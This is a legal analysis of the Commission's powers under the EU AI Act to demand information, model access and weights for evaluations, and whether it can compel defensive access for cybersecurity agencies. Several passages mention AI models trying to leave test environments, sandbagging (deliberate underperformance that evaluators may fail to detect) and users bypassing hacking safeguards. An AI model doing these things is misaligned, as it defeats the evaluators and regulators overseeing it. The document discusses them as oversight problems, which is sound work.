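One could argue that the Act already requires companies to give outsiders access to their models. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and the Commission has endorsed a Code that treats outside testing as part of that evaluation. The companies behind most leading Western models have signed the Code. A signatory that refused all outside testing without relying on an exception would struggle to show that it was following the Code.

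But this duty is much narrower than a right of access for public authorities. The company chooses its evaluators, and they test the model so that the company can meet its own obligations. They must be financially independent of the company, though the definition does not clearly rule out a fee. An unwelcome result does not automatically stop a release, because the company decides whether the risks are acceptable.

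A public body such as ENISA could perhaps serve as an evaluator if the company chose it, but it could not force the company to choose it. Serving as an evaluator would also not amount to defensive access, and neither Article 55 nor the Code gives anyone a right to that access.

The European Commission plans to propose criteria for evaluators under the Code and to support a new EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. Companies could then choose a European evaluator or another one. The Commission must use its powers under Article 92 if it wants to pick the testers itself or test a model that the company would rather keep closed.

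## What access can the Commission demand in order to evaluate a model?

The Commission can order a provider to let officials or outside experts run its model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Industry associations argue that parts of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out how the Commission obtains this access, go further than the AI Act allows. The Act's wording probably supports the rules on access, but the Commission has a much weaker case for the rule that lets it temporarily ban a model before opening proceedings.

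### Who can start an investigation

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the rules for model providers (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A national authority that wants a model tested can ask the Commission to act but can't order the test.

Article 89 makes the AI Office responsible for monitoring providers, including whether signatories follow the Code of Practice. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office if they suspect a breach. The Future of Life Institute considers them well placed to do so, because they receive documentation about the model and know it better than most outsiders. But their business depends on the provider. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, warned that a provider could retaliate with higher prices, worse service or none at all,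 and asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential. The final regulation contains no specific rule requiring this.

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification as one with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also requires a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for it, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to use its powers or close the matter, but it has no duty to investigate.

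The panel cannot question a provider directly. A panel member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to request documents, but only if a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Commission obtains the documents, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the same task may see them. Many alerts will probably depend on public evidence, such as published research or reports of attacks.

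### Documents and information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must write under Articles 53 and 55. It can also request "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The provider may therefore have to answer new questions as well as hand over existing documents. For example, officials could ask how often a model tried to leave its test environment, even if no document gives the number.

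The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request, an organised exchange of questions and answers, but does not have to.

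Any additional information the Commission requests under Article 91 must serve to assess compliance. This limits the Commission very little where a model poses systemic risk, because the provider has such a broad duty to assess and reduce that risk that most questions about the model's dangers are also questions about compliance. However, Article 91 doesn't give anyone the right to run the model.

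### Two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 allows an evaluation on two grounds, which have different conditions.

Under Article 92(1)(a), the AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only where the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Suppose a provider reports that its safeguards block almost every hacking request, but its records don't show how it measured this. If the AI Office asks for the missing details and receives a vague reply, it can test the safeguards itself. If it tested them without asking first, the provider would have a strong objection. The Act doesn't define "insufficient", so the AI Office and the provider could disagree about how poor the answers must be.

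Under Article 92(1)(b), the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The model must be classified as posing systemic risk, but the AI Office doesn't have to request documents first or suspect the provider of breaking any rule. Under the Act, an alert from the scientific panel is a particular reason to use this power, but it isn't required. An investigation of systemic risk can therefore begin with an evaluation of the model. Christoph describes the AI Office's powers as designed to escalate from information to evaluation to corrective measures, which is accurate for compliance checks, but systemic risk investigations need not follow that order.

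CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, asked the Commission to clarify that access to a model is "only a measure of last resort". The Act already comes close to this for compliance checks but sets no such condition for systemic risk. The difference is justified because a provider's documents cannot reveal a danger that the provider has failed to notice. Article 78(2), which CCIA Europe cites, still limits the Commission's AI Office to data strictly necessary for exercising its powers.

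The panel can issue an alert about a model that the Commission has not yet classified as posing systemic risk, such as a small model trained with little computation. The Commission would have to designate the model before it could investigate systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b). Until then, it could evaluate the model only for compliance with the more basic duties.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board on either ground, but the Board only gives an opinion and has no veto. The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures for reducing risk. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this dialogue to be compulsory because the discussion could show that the Commission needs less access than it first thought. The final regulation leaves the dialogue optional.

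A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. The purpose matters most, because the provider and a court can compare it with the access requested. If officials only want to know whether customers can bypass a model's filters, they will struggle to justify asking for the weights. Article 92(5) obliges the provider or its EU representative to comply, despite the word "request".

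### What an access decision can require

Article 92(3) lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to adopt a formal decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and sets a time limit. A decision that demanded only "full access" would not meet this requirement. The Commission says the requirement is there for legal certainty and proportionality.

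The decision may also set minimum technical standards, such as the speed of the connection and the number of requests it must handle. Testers may have to run a hacking task thousands of times to learn how often a model succeeds. Without such standards, a provider could obey the decision and still make the evaluation impossible by supplying a very slow connection.

Under Article 2(2), access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It may include an API, internal access, source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with the model. It may also include all levels of access that the provider grants its employees, "but is not limited to" them, so the Commission could ask for a testing tool that no employee currently uses.

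The Commission's March 2026 draft of these rules referred to "all levels of access granted to employees" (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, 2026). AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this standard would vary between providers. The objection has some merit, because a company that lets all its researchers handle the weights could face a wider demand than one that limits the weights to a small team. BSA wanted to delete the reference. The Commission kept it and made it more open-ended, but added the sentence requiring access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

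The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A daily limit on requests could be such a constraint, as could terms of use that forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards. Uuk had asked the Commission to list versions of the model without safeguards among the things it can request, but the Commission did not. Even so, a filter that stops testers from measuring what a model can do would seem to be such a constraint.

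The regulation leaves open whether access to the weights means receiving a copy of them, which may be the most important practical question for providers. BSA argues that regulators elsewhere expect developers to guard their weights closely, and that compulsory access would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or less respect for the law. It suggests testing models in secure environments that the developer controls. The Commission could accept much of this and still get access, because it sets the conditions in its decision. It could have experts work with the weights on the provider's own servers, which would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen from the Commission's servers.

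Another difficulty is that providers may not control the infrastructure that hosts their models. Many rent servers from cloud companies, and once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of other organisations may run it. BSA asked the Commission to limit the rule to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls. The final text has no such limit, but an order addressed to a provider cannot give that provider rights over someone else's data centre. The Future of Life Institute notes that providers also have a broad duty to cooperate with the Commission. That duty might require a provider to ask its cloud company for permission, but not to obtain it.

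The Commission may also require the provider to disable logs that could track or record its access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports the rule because a provider that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. CCIA Europe replies that logs help keep a model secure, which Article 55(1)(d) requires, and that other regulators may also require them. BSA proposes a jointly agreed logging system.

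The concerns for and against logging are both reasonable, but their weight depends on the level of access. Someone who tests a model through an API can do little damage to its security, while the provider could learn a great deal from a log of the questions. If experts handle the weights, a later leak would be very hard to trace without a log. The Commission partly accepted the industry's point. The draft had allowed it to order providers to "disable and remove" logging measures, but the final version mentions only disabling them.

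### Who carries out the tests

Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission choose independent experts through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or under EU procurement rules. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts "from the scientific panel" to conduct evaluations. CCIA Europe objected to the use of panel members, arguing that the Act does not give the panel this task. Its concern about impartiality is stronger, because an expert could vote for an alert about a model and then help to decide whether the alert was justified. The rules on the panel require the Commission to check whether an appointment as evaluator would compromise the expert's current panel work, but not whether that work might bias the evaluation.

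Article 3 requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one over at least the previous 12 months. These links don't automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and protect confidential information. Uuk compares this unfavourably with the European Medicines Agency, which excludes experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Yet he also recommends admitting people straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. Christoph also thinks there are very few evaluators for frontier models.

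The draft gave providers no formal way to object to an expert, as CCIA Europe complained. The final version allows them to submit "reasoned observations" if an expert lacks the required expertise or independence. Even if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, the Commission may dismiss the expert but doesn't have to. The dismissal provision also cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, apparently because the drafters didn't update a cross-reference.

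### Does the list of access types go beyond the Act?

The legislator may let the Commission adopt implementing acts under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) where a law needs uniform conditions for its application. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13), a 2014 case about the EU's job-search network, the Court of Justice explained that such acts may add detail to the parent law if they follow its general aims and are necessary or appropriate for implementing it. However, the added detail may not supplement or amend that law, even on minor points.

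The line between detailing a law and adding to it is not sharp. In *Fenix International* (C-695/20), decided in 2023, the operator of the website OnlyFans challenged an implementing rule that presumed online platforms to be the sellers of digital services for VAT purposes. The parent directive had a general rule about intermediaries but did not mention platforms. The Court upheld the implementing rule as a clarification of the general one. An implementing act can therefore mention something that the parent law doesn't, provided the law's general rule already covers it.

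The case against including weights starts with the wording of Article 92(3), which names APIs and source code but not weights. The legislators knew the term, since Article 53(2) uses it to describe open-source models. BSA also argues that anyone holding the weights can retrain and repurpose the model, which goes well beyond what an assessment requires. CCIA Europe reads Article 92(3) as making API access the norm and deeper access the exception, and contrasts this with what it calls unlimited access in the draft.

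However, the phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad, and the word "including" shows that source code is only an example. Article 92(3) gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the weights are the main part of any such model. It would be strange if officials could read the code that runs a model but not examine the weights that produce its behaviour.

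Uuk also argues on practical grounds that if the purpose of Article 92 is to find systemic risks, the Commission needs a way to detect "sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by a model. When METR, an independent testing organisation, evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup could not reliably detect sandbagging and that it had limited information for interpreting the results.

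The argument that the Commission must try API access first is also weak. Article 92(3) joins APIs and other technical means with "or" and does not rank them. The legislators did rank the options in Article 74(13), which lets national authorities see the source code of a high-risk AI system only if this is necessary and other testing methods have failed or proved insufficient. Article 92(3) has no such restriction, although proportionality may still require the Commission to try API access first in a particular case.

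BSA also points out that the Code of Practice does not require signatories to give outside evaluators the weights. This is weak evidence of what the Commission can demand, because a voluntary code cannot narrow a power the Act gives a regulator.

Employee-level access is lawful on the same reasoning, as long as it concerns the model and serves the stated purpose. An order covering the company's unrelated research or customer files would not meet those conditions. BSA argues that modifying the system state is intervention, whereas Article 92 allows only evaluation. The final wording partly addresses this by referring to the system state "during interaction with the model". Changing the model's working information in a test session is an ordinary experiment, but altering the service customers use would be very hard to defend as evaluation.

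A provider might gain little by persuading the Court to strike out the reference to weights, because the Commission's power comes from Article 92(3) of the Act, which would remain in force. A court would then have to decide whether weights count as "appropriate technical means" in the case before it. So a provider would probably do better to challenge a particular decision that demands more than its stated purpose requires.

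### Banning a model before proceedings open

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation concerns interim measures rather than access. Before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission may order urgent measures against a provider, including preventing a model "from being made available on the market". To do so, it must find both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an apparent infringement of the Act.

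CCIA Europe argues that this exceeds the Act, which it says grants such powers only over AI systems. That overstates the case, because Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But Article 93 contains no fast procedure based on an apparent infringement, and the Implementing Regulation does not cite it as a legal basis. The Regulation relies instead on Article 92(6), which covers arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings on fines, and neither covers a temporary ban.

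Other EU laws strengthen this objection. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies, both give the Commission interim powers in the legislation itself. The AI Act's chapter on enforcement against model providers contains no such powers. In *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10) in 2012, the Court annulled implementing rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders, partly because they gave border guards coercive powers that required political choices by the legislator. A ban on a widely used model could also affect thousands of businesses that rely on it.

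The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (792/79 R), a competition case from 1980. The Court accepted that the Commission could order interim measures, although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because the Commission could not otherwise enforce the rules effectively. Uuk makes a similar argument about AI, where harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through the products that use it. On this view, Article 93 already lets the Commission restrict a model, and Article 5(3) merely sets out a way to use that power urgently.

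That argument has limits, because the Court held in *Ford* (228 and 229/82, 1984) that an interim measure must stay within what the final decision could order. The proceedings that Article 5 describes end in a fine, not a ban, so the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 for the final measure too. Article 5(3) therefore seems considerably more likely to fail in court than the rules on access. The Court could annul it without affecting the Commission's right to evaluate models.

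The power is also limited to the period before the Commission opens proceedings. Uuk called this restriction arbitrary, but the Commission kept it. Under the regulation's wording, the Commission therefore cannot order a new interim measure under Article 5(3) once proceedings have begun, even if a model becomes more dangerous during them.

### From an alert to an access decision

Suppose an American company sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. Researchers publish a way around its safeguards and show that the model can then break into the control system of a waterworks. The scientific panel examines their evidence, and 31 members vote for an alert. The provider has no right to comment before the vote. It probably can't challenge the alert in court, because an alert imposes no obligation on the provider.

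The AI Office now has two weeks to decide. It informs the AI Board and chooses to investigate systemic risk, while three panel members begin advising the Commission on the case. The provider still has no formal way to object, though it can write to the AI Office to say, for instance, that it has already fixed the weakness.

The AI Office could go directly to an evaluation, but it first requests the provider's test results under Article 91. The provider can object that some of the information is unnecessary for assessing compliance. It can also ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

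The AI Office then invites the provider to a structured dialogue. This is the provider's best opportunity to limit the access, because the Commission has not yet committed to a method. The provider might offer experts an API connection to a version without filters, so that nobody outside the company has to handle the weights. The AI Office can reject the offer. It is also free to skip the dialogue, even if the provider asks for one.

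Next, the AI Office consults the Board, and the Commission appoints two outside experts. The provider takes no part in the Board's discussion, but it could later ask a court to annul the decision if the AI Office had not consulted the Board. The provider learns that one of the experts worked under contract for a competitor eight months earlier, and submits reasoned observations. The Commission must consider the contract when it assesses the expert's independence, but may still keep the expert.

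The Commission now prepares a decision demanding the weights. It is unclear whether it must hear the provider first. Article 94 of the Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, the general law on product checks. These rights include at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, except in urgent cases. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* reproduces the recital that describes them as a safeguard.

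The provider could argue that an access decision is such a measure, and the Commission could reply that the decision is only a step in the investigation. The Implementing Regulation provides for no hearing at this stage, and AI & Partners criticised the draft because a provider could not contest the terms of access before having to comply. The provider's argument seems reasonable when the Commission wants the weights but does not need them urgently, and would be weaker if the model were already causing damage.

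After receiving the decision, the provider can ask for an extension. It also has two months to bring a case before the EU's General Court. It could argue that the Commission gave inadequate reasons, that API access would have been enough, or that the Implementing Regulation is invalid. Bringing the case does not suspend the decision. A provider that wants a suspension must apply for it separately and show that compliance would cause serious and irreparable harm. A provider ordered to hand over a copy of its weights has a much better chance of showing this than one ordered to open an API, because a leak of the weights would be irreversible.

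## Can the EU require access for its cybersecurity agency, national authorities or companies?

An access decision under Article 92 could give experts working for the Commission access to a model such as Mythos. But the AI Act gives ENISA, a national agency or a power company no right to use the model to look for flaws in its own systems, and the Commission probably cannot create such a right by order. The Commission can involve cybersecurity agencies in an evaluation and pass on some of the findings. If a provider promises to share its model with defenders, the Commission may also be able to enforce that promise.

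### ENISA or a national agency as evaluator

Article 92(2) lets the Commission appoint "independent experts" and does not exclude public bodies. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires the Commission to consider shared ownership, governance and personnel when it assesses an expert's independence. These criteria would make little sense if only individuals could be experts. ENISA or Germany's BSI could therefore probably be appointed, if it passed the selection procedure and its mandate allowed it.

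Article 92 does not name national authorities, but this gives a provider only a weak objection, because "independent experts" is a broad term and the legislators wrote Article 92 two years before Article 75a, which does name them. For investigations of AI systems, Article 75a(7) expressly allows the AI Office to appoint experts, investigative teams and auditors from national authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

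ENISA's dealings with AI companies pose a more awkward problem, because an agency that obtains defensive access by agreement may become a less suitable evaluator. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that by September 2026 ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. If ENISA signed contracts to get these models, the Commission would have to weigh those contracts, and a provider could cite them in its observations on the agency's independence.

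Once appointed, ENISA would test the model on the Commission's behalf and could do no more with it than the Commission could. The provider has to give access only to elements of the model that are "necessary to achieve the objectives set out in Article 92(1)". Those objectives are to check compliance and to investigate systemic risk, and they do not include repairing Europe's software.

If the Commission wants to know how easily a new model can break into a water company's control systems, ENISA's testers could build a copy of a Dutch pumping station's network and let the model attack it. This would answer the Commission's question, and the operator that supplied the network plans might also learn something useful. But the access decision would not cover using the model on the live systems of 200 utilities to draw up a list of repairs, because that would be defensive work.

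The Commission could try to get round this by describing a repair programme as an evaluation. The provider could then ask the EU's courts to annul the decision for misuse of powers. In *Fedesa* (C-331/88), a 1990 case about hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice said that an institution misuses its powers if its exclusive or main purpose differs from the one it states. That is hard to prove, and an evaluation that also helped some defenders would survive the challenge as long as the Commission really wanted to measure the risk.

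Conversely, ENISA could hardly run compliance tests for the AI Office under an agreement that limited it to defensive use. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that members of Project Glasswing may use Mythos only for defensive purposes. It therefore matters which body receives a model. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 in May 2026, a spokesperson could not yet say whether it would go to ENISA, the AI Office or DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to monitor the model's deployment and address security concerns. If the Commission had ordered access under Article 92, it would have had to settle the purpose in advance.

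### Passing on what evaluators learn

If the Commission cannot lend out the model, it may still be able to share results. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code. Authorities must also delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*. Outside experts have the same duties and must also comply with Article 339 TFEU, the treaty rule on professional secrecy, which continues to bind EU officials after they leave their posts.

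However, under Article 78(4), these rules do not affect authorities' rights and obligations on "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings". The Commission can therefore warn people about a danger without publishing the provider's secrets.

How much the Commission can share depends on the kind of result. If the model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used firewall during the test on the pumping station, the Commission should be able to tell the firewall's manufacturer, because the flaw is in another company's product and the AI provider can't easily call it a trade secret. A full record of how the model found the flaw is more sensitive, because it may reveal how the model and its tools work. The Commission would have to remove those details before sending anything to a company. A general finding, such as that the model can now break into a certain type of control system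 without help, falls between the two. Operators could use it to decide what to protect first, but the provider may regard its model's exact abilities as commercially sensitive.

Two older competition cases suggest how the Court might treat information that passes from the Commission to national authorities. In a 1992 case involving Spanish banks (C-67/91), the Court held that national authorities could not use information from a Commission investigation as evidence in their own competition cases, but could consider it when deciding whether to open a case. In *SEP* (C-36/92 P, 1994), a Dutch electricity company did not want the Commission to show one of its contracts to the Dutch authorities. The Court held that in such cases the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and let the company challenge it before sharing the document.

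The comparison with the Spanish banks is imperfect, because the competition rules of the time expressly limited the use of information to the purpose of the request. Article 75a(8) of the AI Act has a similar limit for information about AI systems, but Article 92 has none for models. A provider would have to rely instead on the purpose stated in the access decision and on Article 78. Even so, a BSI expert who had helped with an evaluation could probably change the agency's priorities afterwards, but could not give colleagues the test records.

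Article 78(5) allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately. No similar provision covers banks, hospitals or software companies.

Warnings are useful but a poor substitute for access to the model, because they cover only the products that the evaluators tested. A power company that wants to check its own code, or recheck it after an update, needs to run the model itself.

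### What national authorities and companies can ask for

Article 88(2) of the AI Act allows market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act's rules on products, to ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers. The request must be "necessary and proportionate" to help the authority with its tasks under the Act. A cybersecurity agency can make a request only if its government has also made it a market surveillance authority, and even then, protecting the country's networks is not a task under the Act. The Commission does not have to agree to a request, and it has no deadline for replying.

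Article 75(3) applies when an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the model inside. After making "all appropriate efforts" to get the information, the authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access to it. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. For example, an authority investigating software that helps control an electricity grid and runs on an American model could use this route to get information about the model, but not the model itself. The route will be of little use before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

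The Digital Omnibus also lets a national authority ask the AI Office to investigate a product, such as a chatbot, whose maker also developed the model inside it. The authority must have good reason to suspect that the product breaks the Act. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and answer within four months. If it investigates, it can order access to the product and bring in national experts, and it must share what they find with the relevant national authorities. National experts could then use a system that runs on a frontier model. But they would be investigating a suspected breach, and under Article 75a(8) the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

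Companies can demand even less. An amended Article 25 will require the original provider of an AI system to give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation" to a firm that turns the system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general assistant to screen job applicants. The access is meant to let the firm meet its obligations. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 would not help a bank that wanted to scan its payment software for flaws, because the bank would not be building a high-risk system.

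### Could the Commission order early access as a safety measure?

The best legal argument for compulsory defensive access relies on Article 93, which lets the Commission request three kinds of measures from providers "where necessary and appropriate".

Under Article 93(1)(a), the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, for instance by writing missing documentation or appointing a representative in the EU. Article 53 entitles firms that build on a model to documents about it, which is the closest this power comes to making providers share with companies.

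Article 93(1)(a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties specific to systemic risk. If a provider neglects those duties, the Commission can fine it but cannot use point (a) to order improvements. It must rely on one of the other two powers.

Article 93(1)(b) lets the Commission request "mitigation measures" only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. Neither a newspaper report about a dangerous model nor the provider's own test results would be enough.

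Under Article 93(1)(c), the Commission can request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke shows. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall returns it to the provider or disables it. Applied to models, these measures would reduce Europeans' access.

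Early access for defenders would therefore have to count as a "mitigation measure" under Article 93(1)(b). The Act does not define the term, and there is a serious argument that it includes such access. How much damage a hacking model can do depends partly on how many flaws remain for attackers to find. If the people who maintain Europe's most important software can use the model for two months before everyone else, they can repair many of those flaws, and the model will be less dangerous when it is released. Article 93 does not limit mitigation to changes in the model itself. The Code of Practice also treats mitigation broadly. Its examples of safety mitigations, in Measure 5.1, include staging access to a model and offering others tools to reduce the model's risks.

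The European Commission's Action Plan of July 2026 supports this reading. It says the planned Blueprint on access for defenders will identify "possible safety mitigation measures" that can complement providers' management of systemic risk, and refers to Article 55(1)(b). The Commission seems to believe that sharing a model with defenders can mitigate its risks.

But the Commission cannot necessarily impose a measure just because a provider may choose it. An order to share a model would force a company to supply its most sensitive product to organisations it had not selected, which would limit its freedom to conduct a business and its property rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both, and Article 52 of the Charter requires the law to provide for any such limits. When the legislators wanted one company to give another technical access, in Article 25 of the AI Act, they specified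 who would get it, for what purpose and when the duty would not apply. It would be odd if they had created a much larger duty in Article 93 without mentioning it.

A provider would also have a good argument that wider access can increase the risk of misuse, because every additional user has an account that a criminal could steal. The provider could offer to scan important European software itself and send the results to the maintainers, which would protect much of the same software without giving anyone else access to the model. To require access anyway, the Commission would have to explain why this was not enough.

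Timing is another weakness. Defenders benefit most from access before a general release, but Article 93(1)(b) requires the Commission to first evaluate the model enough to have a well-supported concern. By then the model may have been on sale for months. If the provider has kept the model out of the EU, the Commission has no power to evaluate it.

The arguments against compulsory access seem stronger, especially if the Commission wanted to name a particular recipient. Giving the model to one bank would do little to reduce a risk to the whole EU. A request covering the maintainers of widely used software would be easier to defend, but a court would probably still want clearer authority from the legislators.

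The Commission might do better to restrict general sales in the EU until maintainers of critical software had used the model for, say, 60 days. This could be a restriction under Article 93(1)(c), which does not expressly require an evaluation, although the Commission would still need evidence that the delay was necessary. The provider could still give nobody access and stay out of the European market. A company that wanted European customers would be under considerable pressure to cooperate, and might argue in court that the restriction was really an order to supply.

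### Turning a promise into an obligation

Article 93(3) is a firmer legal basis. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

A provider could, for example, commit to giving ENISA and the maintainers of certain open-source software early access to each new model with advanced hacking abilities. The commitment must still consist of "mitigation measures to address a systemic risk at Union level", but the provider would have little reason to dispute what that phrase means in its own offer. In *Alrosa* (C-441/07 P), a 2010 competition case about diamond sales to De Beers, the Court of Justice accepted that companies offering similar commitments may concede more than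 the Commission could have ordered.

Such a deal could appeal to a provider that already runs an access programme and faces an investigation. The provider would add some European organisations to the programme, and the investigation would end. But a provider has little reason to make a voluntary arrangement binding without a credible threat of stricter measures.

It is less clear what would happen if the provider later broke its promise. The European Commission can reopen closed proceedings when a provider does not respect binding commitments. For AI systems, the Digital Omnibus also expressly provides for fines, and for daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Article 93 contains no equivalent for models. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a measure it requested under Article 93, but the provider could argue that it had offered the access itself and the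 Commission had never requested it. Article 93 also gives ENISA and software maintainers no right to claim the promised access, so they would have to ask the Commission to enforce the commitment.

### Staged release as a reason to refuse

Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice also helps providers that want to withhold access from Europeans. If staged access is an accepted way to reduce systemic risk, a provider can give a model to a few chosen partners and make everyone else wait. The Code does not specify who those partners should be or require any of them to be European.

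As a result, the more dangerous a model is, the more the AI Office should learn about it and the stronger the provider's grounds for refusing others access. A signatory that finds dangerous hacking abilities in its model must describe them to the AI Office in its Model Report if it places the model on the EU market. It can then cite the same abilities as its reason for refusing access to a hospital in Lyon.

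Safety does not justify every refusal. Suppose a provider accepts an American bank and rejects a French one with equally good security. The French bank's customers need protection just as much, and its staff are no more likely to misuse the model. The AI Office could ask how the provider chose its partners and whether its criteria reduce the risk. But neither the Act nor the Code requires providers to treat applicants equally, so the AI Office could criticise the selection but could not make the provider give the French bank access.

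The European Commission accepts in its Action Plan that limits on access "may be justified on safety grounds", but it complains that providers are often not open about the criteria and the process. This may prevent authorities and operators of critical infrastructure from using the models in time.

### The Commission's own answer

The Commission published the Action Plan less than four weeks before its enforcement powers began. The plan lists what the Commission can do when providers breach the systemic-risk rules: request information, request access for evaluations, require mitigation, impose fines, and restrict or remove a model. The list does not include ordering access for defenders, although the plan was an obvious place to mention that power if the Commission believed it had one. This suggests that the Commission does not read the Act as granting the power, though a policy document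 cannot take away a power that the Act contains.

For defenders, the plan proposes the Blueprint, which the Commission is to write with ENISA. It is to set criteria for different types of organisations and explain how to identify those that qualify. It should also include security conditions for recipients and a mechanism to make it easier for providers to grant access. Providers would tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations that already have a model would share what they learn.

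All of this depends on cooperation because the Blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

In the summer, the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* described the Blueprint as future work, and the Commission did not appear to have published it by early December. The Blueprint's criteria are therefore unknown beyond the plan's outline.

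If providers follow the Blueprint, early notice of new access programmes could still let ENISA apply before a version becomes outdated. When ENISA received Mythos 5, it did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, will not supply models either. Participants will pay their own costs, use their own tools and test their models on simulated networks, so that a mistake does not shut down a real power station. ENISA will decide who may use the platform and will combine the results. Testers will assess whether a model suits a particular security task, while evaluators under the AI Act assess how dangerous it is and how well its safeguards work. The European Commission considers that these jobs need different skills and resources.

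Under the plan, the Blueprint should also set out what the EU would do if a provider or a foreign government restricted or withdrew a model that Europeans had come to rely on. The plan does not suggest that the EU could order the provider to restore access. Where Europeans need timely access for general use, the Commission will explore joint procurement, in which it and the member states would buy access together. A large joint order might persuade a reluctant provider to sell, but the provider could still refuse.

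## How do the AI Act's systemic-risk rules fit with the Cyber Resilience Act?

Commission officials often mention the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) alongside the AI Act when politicians ask whether the EU can cope with models such as Mythos. In May 2026 Despina Spanou, a deputy director-general at DG CNECT, told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that the two laws together would give AI with systemic risks, and products that use AI, "a high level of cyber security", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. But the CRA mainly deals with how vulnerable products are to attack, while the main worry about Mythos is that people could use it to carry out attacks. From December 2027 the CRA will give national authorities some access to companies' products and files, but it gives defenders no right to use a model.

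### Two problems called cybersecurity

A company with a model like Mythos has to stop outsiders from stealing or tampering with it, and stop customers from using it to break into other people's systems. People call both tasks cybersecurity, but a company can succeed at one and fail at the other, for example by guarding its weights perfectly while selling a chatbot that writes working attacks for anyone who asks.

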